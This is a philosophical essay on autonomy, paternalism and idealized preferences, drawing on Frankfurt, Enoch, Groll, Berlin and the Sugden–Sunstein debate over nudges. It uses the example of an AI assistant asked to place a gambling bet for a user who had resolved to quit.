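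As Killmister explains in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, David Velleman and Michael Bratman think that a desire speaks for a person only if she treats it as giving her a reason to act. Wanting the desire to move her isn't enough, since she might want that only to be rid of it. Killmister shows that this condition is still ambiguous. Sally thinks her fear of flying is irrational, but she regards it as part of who she is, and drives to her holiday because of it. She endorses the fear as a reason for action without endorsing it as reasonable. Killmister concludes that these are separate kinds of endorsement, and that a person can be more autonomous in one respect than in the other. So Nora might think her loyalty to a hopeless team is silly and still consider it a good reason to bet on them. An observer who asked only whether she found the loyalty reasonable would get a misleading answer.

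Frankfurt's later work offers a different reply that relies less on what a person thinks about her desires. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham describes Frankfurt's view that love limits what a person can will. Someone who loves another person can't help being moved by that person's interests, whatever she concludes. This fits Jude well, who goes on loving Sue while he tells himself that he doesn't. It may also fit Huck, who finds that he cannot betray Jim. It is less useful when a person's loves conflict, as they would if Daniel loved both a man and the God he believes forbids that love.

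Another approach is to consider the person's whole psychology. Whittingham reports that Laura Ekstrom identifies the self with a person's beliefs and the preferences she formed in pursuit of the good, and counts an action as autonomous when the preference behind it fits with the rest. On this view, Daniel's shame would lack authority if it were an isolated leftover from a faith he had abandoned, but would probably have authority if the faith still organized his friendships, work and hopes. Whittingham objects to giving any part of the self this authority. She proposes that autonomy comes in degrees and depends on how rich and broad a perspective a person brings to a decision. Daniel would then be more autonomous if he considered his faith, loneliness and attraction when deciding than if he refused to think about one of them.

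This is the most promising reply for understanding Daniel, because both his attraction and his conscience count as evidence about him. It is harder to use on someone else's behalf, because the more of a person's life an observer has to weigh, the more room he has to favor the parts he admires. Looking at the whole person therefore makes us depend less on what she says about herself and more on the observer.

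Christman answers this difficulty by distinguishing two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know themselves best, which the evidence about introspection calls into question. The other is that they are the ones who must accept or reject their commitments, however well they understand them. Christman is writing about citizens deliberating over political principles, and he doesn't claim that failures of self-knowledge are irrelevant. But the distinction applies to Daniel too. A perceptive friend might predict better than Daniel which life would make him happy. That would be a reason to listen to the friend, but it wouldn't entitle the friend to decide whether Daniel leaves the church.

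## Does respect attach to an autonomous will or to the person's right to decide?

Daniel's friend may understand him better than he understands himself and still have no right to decide whether he leaves the church. This is a reason to doubt step 1 of the argument, which moved from respecting a person's autonomy to respecting her autonomous will. What the friend owes Daniel may depend less on which desires are truly Daniel's than on who has the right to decide.

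Christman's two reasons for letting people speak for themselves correspond to two kinds of authority. A person has *epistemic authority* over her values if she knows them best, and *normative authority* if she is the one entitled to speak for them, however well she knows them. An ambassador has normative authority because she is entitled to speak for her country even if a historian knows it better.

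Christman writes that people may often mistake their motives and interests, but "you always get to speak for yourself". He thinks people keep their normative authority even when they know themselves poorly, because stating a commitment is partly a way of making one. Someone who defends a view in public has to answer for it afterwards, even if she is wrong about what led her to hold it.

Christman develops the point for politics by contrasting two traditions of liberal thought. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, the state exists to coordinate people's separate interests, so it needs accurate reports of those interests, and poor self-knowledge is a serious problem. In the tradition of Kant, political principles are valid for citizens only if the citizens can embrace them, and nobody can embrace a principle on someone else's behalf. Christman prefers the Kantian tradition but doesn't defend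 it at length.

Nobody asks Nora to justify her bet to her fellow citizens, and placing it doesn't commit anyone else to anything. An argument about political legitimacy alone therefore can't show that she has the final say over whether to bet. We also need a reason to think that people have authority over their private choices.

### Autonomy as a benefit and as a claim

Parents may reasonably consider only a small child's welfare when they make her eat her vegetables over her protests. It is different if they press her to eat her broccoli when she comes home in middle age. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, uses this case to distinguish two ways autonomy can matter.

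The parents might think carefully about the broccoli, accept that making her own decisions is part of what makes their adult daughter's life go well, and still conclude that the vegetables would do her more good than the independence. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that they would wrong her even if they were right, because in weighing her autonomy against her diet they have had "one or two thoughts too many". They treat autonomy as a *benefit*, something to want for her because they love her. An adult also has autonomy as a *claim*, the authority to demand, within limits, that others let her make her own choices. In Darwall's view, paternalism is primarily a failure to respect that authority, and only secondarily a mistake about what is good for someone.

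Benefits and claims can also give you reasons for different actions. Suppose that if you interfered with Ann's choice, Ben would be so shocked to see it that he would give up his plan to interfere with Cara's in exactly the same way. If autonomy were only a good to be promoted, you would have no reason on balance to leave Ann alone, since one person will suffer interference whatever you do. But Ann has a claim against you in particular, and you would violate it by interfering.

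Darwall suspects that autonomy as a claim also explains why so many economists and moral theorists count people's preferences. Satisfying a preference doesn't always benefit the person who holds it. An environmentalist may care most about what happens to the planet long after her death, and it is hard to believe she benefits from it in proportion to her concern. Darwall conjectures that the appeal of counting preferences comes instead from the thought that people should have something like a vote in matters that concern them. This would give us a reason to heed Nora's actual preference whatever its quality, since a vote counts even if the voter is uninformed.

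Feinberg's sovereignty is a claim of this sort, based on the idea that a person's life belongs to her. In a passage of *Harm to Self* that *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes, he writes that a rash man endangers only his own life, and for that reason alone "must be the one to decide—for better or worse" what to do with it. Feinberg doesn't claim here that people usually choose well. He concludes that the criminal law may never forbid something merely to give a person a benefit she would not voluntarily seek.

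Feinberg limits this authority to matters that don't directly involve other people's interests, so Nora would be outside her own sphere if she staked money she was holding for her sister. It is partly fair to complain that "it's her life" restates the right to decide instead of explaining it, but the broccoli case suggests that we can recognize the right without first having a deeper theory of it.

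### Settling a question and giving evidence about it

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that doing what a person wants because she wants it isn't enough to respect her will.

He describes two hospital patients who need an operation to insert a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Carl refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. Suppose both men go without the tube, in each case because he didn't want it.

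Someone else has to decide for Carl, and that person should ask what is good for him. His wishes can matter a great deal to the answer. Forcing the operation on him might do him more harm than good, and Groll thinks it may be good even for someone like Carl to shape his own life as far as he can. Groll calls Carl's will *substantially decisive* if these considerations outweigh all the others. Bob's will is *structurally decisive*, because his refusal removes the question of his good from his doctor's deliberation instead of counting as one consideration about his good among others.

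To show that the difference matters, Groll imagines that Bob's doctor treats his wishes as she would treat Carl's. She weighs them along with everything else and announces that she has decided against the operation because Bob doesn't want it. Bob can reasonably reply that it wasn't her decision to make. She has disrespected him even though she did what he wants because he wants it.

Groll also compares demands with claims of fact. If you know that a claim is false, hearing someone assert it gives you no reason to believe it. But a doctor who knows that a refusal will do her patient no good still has a reason to comply with it.

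This problem is not limited to full idealization. An assistant that uses selection or a counterfactual test also treats Nora's request as evidence, either of her deeper attitudes or of what she would conclude after some thought. If her request is like Bob's refusal, treating it as evidence is a mistake even when the assistant places the bet.

However, Bob is refusing something, whereas Nora is asking for something. Groll points out that Bob's right to refuse surgery doesn't give him a right to demand it, because the doctor may have reasons against operating that have nothing to do with his good. But Bob can demand that she not turn him down solely for his own good. Likewise, an assistant that places no bets for anybody isn't overruling Nora.

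A person can have a complaint about disrespect even where she has no obvious right to decide. In Groll's example, Eleanor owns a large company and surveys her employees about banning trans fats from the cafeteria. They all oppose the ban, but she imposes it anyway, solely for their good. Groll suspects that many people, himself included, would have thought the same ban permissible if she had imposed it to cut costs. Another employer, Zella, imposes an identical ban because her employees asked for one. She also does it for their good and doesn't think she needs their permission, but Groll sees nothing wrong with her conduct. He suggests that Eleanor's ban is wrong because of her attitude, since she treats her judgment as a corrective to that of people who are capable of judging for themselves.

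If Groll is right, respect may attach to a person's capacity for sound judgment, whether or not the matter is hers to decide. Nora might have no right to the assistant's help and still be able to complain fairly if it refused because it expected her to judge badly.

Groll leaves open what is wrong with acting on that expectation if it is well founded. He calls this a hard question and says that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy, which he defers.

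### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, offers part of such an account. To answer whether it can ever matter that someone *would* have consented to something, he needed to distinguish two values that people call autonomy. One is non-alienation, by which he means a match between a person's life and her deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the last word.

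Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt. If he says that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway, and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. But salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, so she must be offending against his sovereignty.

In another example, two conscious patients refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. The other is terrified of needles and regards his terror as something to overcome. A doctor who transfused either patient would violate that patient's sovereignty. In the Christian Scientist's case, Enoch adds, it would also be "an assault on her very self". If both patients were unconscious, sovereignty would no longer matter in the same way. Enoch thinks the doctor could then treat the anxious patient without serious difficulty, but the Christian Scientist's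 faith would still count against treating her.

Enoch later added a case that he admits is less clear. A woman deeply committed to sexual modesty has a moment of weakness and proposes sex to a man she is having a drink with. If he accepts, he may offend against her autonomy as non-alienation, but certainly not against her sovereignty. He is free to decline for his own reasons, but if he declines only because sex would conflict with her commitments, he may offend against her sovereignty.

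| What someone does | Conflicts with the person's deep commitments? | Denies her or him the last word? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds salt from a man who insists on having it | No | Yes |
| Transfuses a conscious Christian Scientist who refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Transfuses a conscious patient who refuses out of fear | No | Yes |
| Transfuses an unconscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Not in the same way |
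| Accepts a proposal that goes against the proposer's values | Perhaps | No |

Enoch uses Frankfurt's higher-order desires to explain why the Christian Scientist's refusal reflects a deeper commitment than the anxious patient's. She wants to be moved by her desire to refuse, while he may wish that his would go away. Theories of endorsement therefore help identify the commitments that non-alienation protects, but they don't establish who should decide.

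Nora most resembles another patient, the weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as anyone but gives in when facing death and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctor should clearly provide it, but warns that this may be because there are excellent reasons to go on living, or because Christian Science is false. Neither explanation supports helping Nora place tonight's bet, since there are no excellent reasons to place it. If her spring resolution expressed a deep commitment that she still holds, the case for helping her rests largely on sovereignty.

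We would then need to know how much sovereignty matters in its own right. Enoch allows that it may matter only because people who have the last word generally live by their deep commitments. On that view, sovereignty would carry much less weight on a night when Nora was about to act against her own deep commitments. The salt example is some evidence that sovereignty matters independently, but it isn't conclusive, because letting people decide small things might be a good general policy for helping them live by their values. Bob's complaint is better evidence, because the decision wasn't his doctor's to make even though she reached the answer he wanted.

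### Being hard to push around

Sovereignty concerns how other people treat a person, not how her own desires fit together. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett (2014) bases his whole account of autonomy on this idea. He understands self-rule as the absence of rule by others, so he doesn't need a theory of which desires belong to the real self. On his account, a person is autonomous to the extent that other people would find it difficult to subject her to their wills.

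People get one another to do things all the time, and not all of this is subjection. According to Garnett, a threat or an offer generally doesn't subject a person to another's will if either of two conditions is met. The first is that she could still reasonably refuse. For example, an employer's trivial threat doesn't subject a worker to his will if the worker could be expected to stand up to it. The second is that she would endorse the influencer's intention if she knew what it was and how he meant to achieve it, provided that her endorsement doesn't itself result from earlier subjection.

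If someone changes a person's preferences instead of their options, only the condition about endorsement applies. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but he would be if she also secretly gave him a desire to buy her book.

Suppose the bookmaker's messages played a large part in getting Nora to bet. If she would not endorse the bookmaker's plan to catch her when she was tired, it has subjected her to its will. An assistant that secretly steered her away from betting would do the same if she would object to the steering, even if it brought her life closer to her own values. Garnett's account treats the two manipulations alike, which seems right and counts in its favor. His test does involve a hypothetical Nora who knows what others are doing, but she judges their conduct and doesn't have to decide whether her desire to bet is really hers.

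Garnett holds that no one needs perfect resistance to be autonomous. Legal protection, a sense of one's own worth, the ability to reflect critically and even less admirable traits, such as certain kinds of arrogance, all contribute to it. He says that the account is meant for whole persons and isn't designed to determine whether a patient has made an autonomous choice about treatment. On his account, a person who is very hard to manipulate can still be highly autonomous after being manipulated once, but someone whom anyone could manipulate is not autonomous, even if by luck nobody does it.

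The account therefore doesn't show that Nora's request is binding. It would also be dangerous to make the duty of respect depend on how autonomous a person is in Garnett's sense, because the people who are easiest to push around would then have the weakest protection. They need a claim against manipulation because they lack the power to resist it, which is a good reason to separate a person's right to decide from her success at governing herself.

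### Do the tests for a valid decision idealize the person?

Almost everyone who defends a right to decide accepts that some people lack it. Carl lacks it, and so does the child with the vegetables. On the *threshold view*, a person has the right if she is competent enough for the decision at hand, and her actual decision then binds others whether it is wise or foolish. Feinberg takes this view of competence.

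The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, applies the threshold view in its discussion of a clinical case. Patients who demonstrate decision-making capacity may make their own treatment choices, even life-threatening ones that go against medical judgment. But patients lack capacity if they fail to appreciate the likely results of refusing treatment and instead hold false beliefs about them. A decision must also be voluntary, so someone who signs a form at gunpoint has not exercised her right to decide.

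A defender of idealization could argue from these requirements that the right to decide itself involves idealization. If Nora's request binds the assistant only when she is competent, informed and free from pressure, then the assistant must compare her with a Nora who is all these things. The threshold view would then differ from Christman's test only in how much it required.

This seems wrong in simple cases. Suppose Nora means to stake $50 and types $500. We can see that she hasn't decided to stake $500 without imagining a wiser Nora. The assistant can ask whether she meant it, and her answer settles the matter. If she was too drunk to know what she was typing, it can ask again when she is sober. A failed test shows that something went wrong with the actual choice. The remedy, where possible, is to fix the problem and let her decide, whereas full idealization would provide an answer on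 her behalf.

Enoch considers a similar mistake by a composer, who seems to have written a wrong note in her score. He thinks we might respect her sovereignty as well as her deep commitments by correcting it, and he concludes that sovereignty may need some "gentle" idealization. But this argument works only while she is absent. If she is there and insists that the note is right, we might still change it in the name of her deep commitments, but we couldn't plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

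Information is harder to handle than typing errors. Nobody knows everything about a choice, so a test for adequate information must pick out the facts that matter, and these depend partly on the person. Most patients don't care whether a capsule contains pork gelatin, but an observant Muslim may care very much. To judge whether a decision was informed, a doctor may therefore have to consider which of the patient's actual concerns are relevant, and perhaps also a small counterfactual, whether knowing the fact would have changed the patient's mind.

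One way to limit this is to distinguish not knowing what one is choosing from misjudging whether it is worth choosing. Nora doesn't know what she is doing if she thinks she is playing a free demonstration game when the stakes are real, but if she merely overrates her team, she knows what she is doing and is probably making a mistake. Not knowing the bookmaker's margin falls somewhere between these. The assistant can avoid deciding which it is closer to by telling her the margin and then accepting her answer, which is a much smaller intervention than deciding that her request doesn't count.

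Competence tests can also hide a judgment about whether someone chooses well. Groll sees this danger and says that a defective will can't just be a matter of making poor choices, because Bob would then be no different from Carl. Carl must lack the capacity for sound judgment about the operation, while Bob has it and fails to use it. Groll relies on this distinction without explaining it, and it is not always easy to draw. If Nora makes the same bad bet every Saturday for ten years, it is hard to tell whether she lacks the capacity to judge betting soundly or just doesn't exercise it.

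Christman's account of minimal competence suggests one answer. He argues that people who deliberate together about political principles must represent a reasonably consistent point of view. They may be sincerely torn or change their minds. But a person is not a competent deliberator if inconsistent desires sway her in ways she doesn't admit, so that she expresses one desire and then does the opposite. Nora easily meets this standard if she says that she remembers her resolution, feels torn and wants to bet tonight. She might not meet it if she insisted every Saturday that she had never wanted to stop, and every Sunday that she had never wanted to bet.

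Applying the standard requires evidence about the actual Nora over several weeks, but not imagining an improved version of her. Using the standard to decide who may run their own private lives would still be risky. Many people are this inconsistent about food, drink or an old lover, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost the right to decide such matters.

### Do only autonomous preferences command respect?

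Some definitions of paternalism imply that a competent person's choice has a special claim to respect only if the choice itself is autonomous. Groll quotes Tom Beauchamp, who defines paternalism as intentionally overriding a person's "autonomous choices or actions" to benefit her or protect her from harm. On this definition, overriding a choice that wasn't autonomous would not be paternalistic.

Even if consent matters because autonomy is valuable, Enoch thinks it can still matter where a person's autonomy isn't at stake. He is tempted by the opposite view, which would support restricting respect to autonomous choices, but thinks it is false as it stands. A power that exists because of the value of autonomy may acquire "a life of its own". For example, consent might come to symbolize autonomy in a society, so that ignoring a person's consent would insult her even when her choice was not autonomous.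 Enoch does think we have weaker reasons not to interfere with some preferences, such as adaptive preferences shaped by injustice. But he keeps his political conclusions tentative, partly because a person with such preferences still has a claim to sovereignty.

Preferences can still count when they lack authority. Groll used to attend case conferences where some clinicians said that incompetent patients' preferences count for nothing because they lack authority, while others wanted to respect those patients' autonomy just as they would anyone else's. He thinks both groups were partly right. Carl's wishes can't settle the matter as Bob's can, but they may still determine what is best for Carl.

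In *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, Rebecca Walker (2008) argues that medical ethics has trouble finding a single notion of autonomy that serves all its purposes. People sometimes use the word loosely, for anything a competent person freely chooses. Walker considers the common medical notion inadequate, but she finds that doctors can't use the more adequate philosophical accounts to determine which particular choices they must respect. She concludes that both the view of autonomy and the practice of respecting it need revision.

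The argument for idealization faces much the same difficulty, because it needs "autonomous" to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If an autonomous will is whatever a competent person freely decides, step 1 is plausible, but step 2 is false, since people freely decide to do things they don't endorse and would regret on reflection. If an autonomous will is one that meets Frankfurt's or Christman's conditions, step 2 is much more plausible, but step 1 then looks like a substantive claim rather than a definition, namely that others owe deference only to what a person endorses or would not disown. But Bob's doctor owes him deference without finding out whether he identifies with his refusal, and Enoch's daughter should pass the salt without asking what he thinks of his desire for it.

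Endorsement can still affect how wrong it is to override someone. Transfusing the Christian Scientist is worse than transfusing the frightened patient, although both refused. Endorsement can also guide others when a person hasn't made a decision. Suppose Nora asks her assistant to plan her Saturday and says nothing about betting. Leaving out the bet would not overrule her. The assistant has to fill the afternoon with something, and if it knows that she still wants to quit, it has a good reason not to copy what she did last week.

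## Does appeal to a person's real will license others to override her?

It is one thing for Nora's assistant to leave betting out of a Saturday that she asked it to plan. It would be quite another to refuse a bet she had asked for and tell her that the refusal was what she really wanted. The best-known warning against that move comes from the political theorist Isaiah Berlin. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which began as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, distinguishes two things people mean by freedom. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty comes from the wish to be one's own master, so theories of autonomy have more in common with it. Berlin thought this second idea had repeatedly ended up as an excuse for tyranny, and he traced how it happened:

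1. A person who says "I am slave to no man" may come to think that she can also be a slave to her passions. Most people have mastered an impulse at some time, and it is natural to describe this as one part of the self ruling another.
2. She identifies the ruling part with reason, or with her "real" self. Her impulses belong to a lower, "empirical" self, the one that other people meet every day.
3. Somebody else claims to know what her real self needs. The claim is plausible because we sometimes rightly coerce people for the sake of goals, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened.
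4. He then claims that she already wills what he has in mind, even while she consciously resists it.
5. Forcing her is therefore not coercion, since it gives her what she has chosen.

Berlin concedes that step 3 is sometimes true. Coercing a person for his own good may benefit him and even enlarge his liberty. He objects to step 4, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation", because it equates what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. Someone who admits to coercing a person has to justify it, but someone who thinks he is carrying out her own choice sees nothing to justify, and can dismiss her protests as coming from her lower self.

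Berlin thinks that even Kant left an opening for overriding a person in the name of her real will, by conceding that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. A ruler has only his own reason to consult, so he will assume that rational subjects agree with him and that those who disagree are not being rational.

But Berlin doesn't measure freedom by actual wants either. If a tyrant or "hidden persuader" conditions people to want only the life he has invented for them, they can do everything they wish, yet Berlin calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". Nora's bookmaker is a persuader of this kind on a smaller scale. Berlin must therefore also disregard some actual preferences, though he gives no test for which ones.

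### What the warning covers

Of the three ways of looking past a preference, full idealization is the most open to Berlin's charge, because anyone who calls its result Nora's will is doing exactly what he describes. Defenders of full-information theories of a person's good avoid the charge as long as they say only that the result would be good for her.

A counterfactual test leads to error if someone treats its result as a decision the person has made. "You would be appalled if you knew how this habit started" may be true, but it doesn't mean that Nora has turned the bet down. Selection is safer because, if Nora still wants to quit, an assistant that says so is reporting an attitude of hers, not impersonating her. But she also wants to bet and has asked to. If the assistant refuses for the sake of her wish to quit, it still overrides her, and it would be false to say otherwise. Selection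 therefore avoids step 4, but someone who relied on it could still make the mistake in step 5.

Defenders of autonomy can reply to Berlin that procedural accounts leave the content of a person's will to her. Berlin's rationalists assume that all rational people share one true purpose and that their ends fit together in a single pattern, so a sage can work out what someone really wants without asking. Frankfurt and Christman make neither assumption, and Frankfurt's willing addict really does will the drug. Berlin also aims his charge at political theories of self-realization, and Garnett's *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition* lists self-realization and psychological self-government as separate goods that people call positive freedom.

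This reply works well against Berlin's account of the theory, but less well against his worry about the people who would use it. A procedural theory leaves the content of Nora's will up to her, but observers tend to find a person's true self in whatever they themselves approve of. The reply also gets weaker as a theory demands better reasoning, because each added requirement gives others another ground for saying that a choice isn't really Nora's. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* connects Berlin's fear to rationality conditions in particular, and asks whether paternalism should conflict less with autonomy when the person is simply "not as smart as another".

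Another reply is that an account of autonomy doesn't permit anyone to enforce it. Christman imagines parents who keep preempting their adolescent daughter's choices by secretly buying her clothes and a car. She can still examine her own tastes, but her parents wrong her by treating her as though she couldn't. Presumably they would wrong her even if, like Bob's doctor, they chose exactly what she wanted. So knowing what someone autonomously wants doesn't entitle you to arrange it for her.

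That is correct but incomplete. Many people think autonomy is the reason not to interfere with others. If they are right, showing that Nora's desire to bet isn't autonomous would remove the main objection to stopping her, even if no one claimed special permission to do so. Sovereignty still counts against stopping her, because it doesn't depend on the quality of her desire. Berlin makes a similar point when he says that paternalism insults a person's conception of himself as someone determined to live by his own purposes, which need not be rational.

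Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, comes closer than these writers to saying that a person's real will can license others to override her. One case is Mr. R., who is paralyzed in a riding accident and a few days later asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who refused his request would be holding him to values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, and contrasts it with giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks her religion is mistaken. Internal paternalism is easier to justify, Ben-Moshe argues, especially if the person could come to recognize the standard applied to him by deliberating. In that case, his true or ideal self has the "requisite (and conclusive) authority" to approve the interference.

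Ben-Moshe doesn't commit the fallacy in step 5, since calling something "paternalism" means acknowledging that somebody is interfering. Imposing a person's own values on him is also plausibly less bad than imposing a stranger's. But it is hard to see how the true self's authority could be conclusive. Only the actual Mr. R. can exercise it, and he is asking for the ventilator to be disconnected. That he could approve of something doesn't mean that he does. Ben-Moshe notes that if the patient did come to recognize the standard, he would be consenting and paternalism would no longer be at issue. The true self's authority is therefore needed only when the patient himself has not approved.

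### The man at the bridge

Mill's case of the unsafe bridge seems to show that this caution can go too far. For Mill, liberty is doing what one desires, so a bystander who has no time to warn the man crossing the bridge can seize him without really infringing his liberty. This sounds rather like step 5, as Berlin noticed. He mentions the bridge just before turning to the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who, in Berlin's telling, knows what kind of people his uneducated countrymen wish to be, and knows it better than they can.

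But the man at the bridge already has all the desires that matter. He wants to reach the far bank, to use this bridge to get there, and not to fall. He sees no conflict among these desires only because he thinks the bridge is sound. The bystander frustrates his desire to use the bridge for the sake of his desire not to fall, and doesn't have to improve on any of his desires. The bystander does have to suppose that the man would stop if he knew the truth, which is a counterfactual test with one belief corrected, but stopping him serves his actual will. It seems more accurate to say that the bystander briefly restricts the man's liberty, with an excellent justification, than to say that the bystander doesn't restrict it.

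The bystander can also check this supposition almost at once, by explaining the danger and letting go. If the man answers that his child is on the other side and he will take the risk, the reason for holding him is gone. Fichte's pupils can't give this kind of confirmation. Fichte tells them that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now", but by then his education will have taught them to agree. Approval produced by the interference is much weaker evidence of what someone wanted beforehand.

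*Soft paternalism* generalizes from the bridge example. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) defines it as the doctrine that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can make him understand the danger. Feinberg's principle, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), also permits temporary intervention to find out whether harmful conduct is voluntary, so the man may be held back on that ground only for a limited time.

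The bridge example is persuasive because the man is mistaken about a fact. If he knew the bridge was rotten and wanted to cross for the thrill, he and the bystander would disagree about ends, and the bystander would have no error to correct. Berlin opens his lecture with a similar distinction. When people agree on ends, he says, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those.

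Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the bystander does warn the man, who replies that the bridge held yesterday and people always exaggerate. He has heard the relevant fact and doesn't believe it. If disbelief counted as ignorance, soft paternalism would let experts overrule anybody who doubted them, which is very close to what Berlin feared. Mill more cautiously adds in *On Liberty* that when harm is possible but not certain, others should warn the person and not forcibly stop him.

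The bridge case therefore supports only a narrow permission for Nora's assistant to override her. Suppose she asks it to bet on her team because the team's best striker is playing, then boards a flight. Before kick-off, the club announces that he is injured. If the assistant can't reach her, holding back the bet is like turning the man back from the bridge. If it can reach her, it should tell her and do as she says. Refusing tonight's bet because it is bad for her savings is unlike both cases, since she knows what she is asking for and the assistant has time to tell her anything she has overlooked.

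### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, a gentler way of steering people. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any, as when a cafeteria director puts the fruit at the front of the counter. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that they wanted to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". This looks like an answer to Berlin, because the standard is supposed to be the chooser's own.

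Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that the phrase has two meanings and that the book moves between them. It can refer to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to full idealization. Or it can refer to a preference they endorse when calm and still acknowledge when they fail to act on it. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who immediately thanked him. Removing the bowl served a preference they already had, which fits the second meaning. Bill, however, has eaten fatty food for years and thinks his diet is sensible. He may be wrong about its effect on his heart, but he isn't acting against his own judgment, so he would want the nudge only under the idealized conditions of the first meaning.

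Sugden suspects that people like the dinner guests are less common than behavioral economists think. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and knows what dieticians advise, why she keeps choosing cake. She might say that she can't resist it, that a very long life doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better when she is older, that her grandparents were fat and lived for ages, or that expert advice is always changing. She admits a failure of self-control only in the first answer. Some of the others may rest on factual mistakes, but the remark about a long life is mostly about her ends. Jane might also admit that she had resolved to eat less cake and add, "I don't believe in being obsessive about my resolutions." If Nora said this about her resolution, it would be very hard to argue that tonight's bet is a mistake by her own standards.

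Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that the phrase in the title is meant to constrain it. He describes this paternalism as being about means, not ends, and compares a nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. Many nudges fit this description, such as text messages that remind a forgetful patient to take heart medication he wants to take.

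He also surveyed about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, asking whether they had "any issue of self-control", large or small. Of these, 70% said yes (55% agreed somewhat and 15% strongly), 22% disagreed and 8% were neutral. He cited larger surveys too, in which strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany and several other countries approved of nudges toward healthy living.

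Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answered that people may approve of nudges because they think other people need them, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor inconvenience. He complained that the self-control question was very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He thought a better test would be how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts for a time. According to a news report he cites, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had about 3,000 accounts locked each week.

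That is roughly 0.1% of users a week, or about 6% a year if nobody used the button twice. Both men's numbers are weak evidence. Sunstein's 70% includes anyone with a minor weakness, such as eating too many biscuits, and doesn't measure how many people regard a particular choice as a mistake. Sugden's figure leaves out gamblers who want to cut down but not lock themselves out, and those who have never noticed the button. Sugden admits that he has not explored the data. It does seem clear that some people acknowledge a problem and others don't, so a nudger can't assume that any given person does.

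Sunstein concedes that his criterion sometimes gives no answer. Mary's employer could enroll her automatically in a cheap health plan or an expensive one, and she would be happy with either, have no wish to switch, and judge herself better off with whichever she was given. In such cases, Sunstein says, some direct inquiry into welfare is unavoidable. He recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother. Mary's contentment has the same weakness as the later agreement of Fichte's pupils, because the plan she was given helped to produce it. Sugden adds that such contentment may not last. A patient whose doctor stressed the benefits of an operation may agree to it, then read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused.

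### The rational agent inside

Asking which plan Mary would prefer if nothing distorted her thinking may not settle her case. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that there may be no such preference. They discuss an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. Students who had to choose between the mug and some money gave it a median value of $3.12. Those who had already received the mug, and were asked at what price they would sell it back, gave a median of $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the first price is too low or the second too high.

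Many behavioral economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct the person's underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues object that this approach models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the mistakes, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

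They test the picture with a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose that these reasons don't settle which is better overall, that he still feels Joe's inclination toward the more prominent item, and that acting on it breaks no principle of good reasoning. Then his choice depends on the display too, and the cafeteria director can't learn from him what Joe "really" prefers.

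*Nudge* might still be defended against this objection by appealing to Joe's health. But the director would then be relying on her own view of what is good for Joe, and would have no grounds for calling that view his. The objection also strengthens Berlin's case, because the impersonator Berlin describes claims to know what someone's real self has chosen, and in cases like Joe's the real self may not have chosen anything.

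*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for underlying preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another, not how she reasoned her way to them. This answers the complaint about psychology, because the defense doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent. But consistency doesn't determine what the mug is worth to her, since someone who always values it at $3 is as consistent as someone who always values it at $7.

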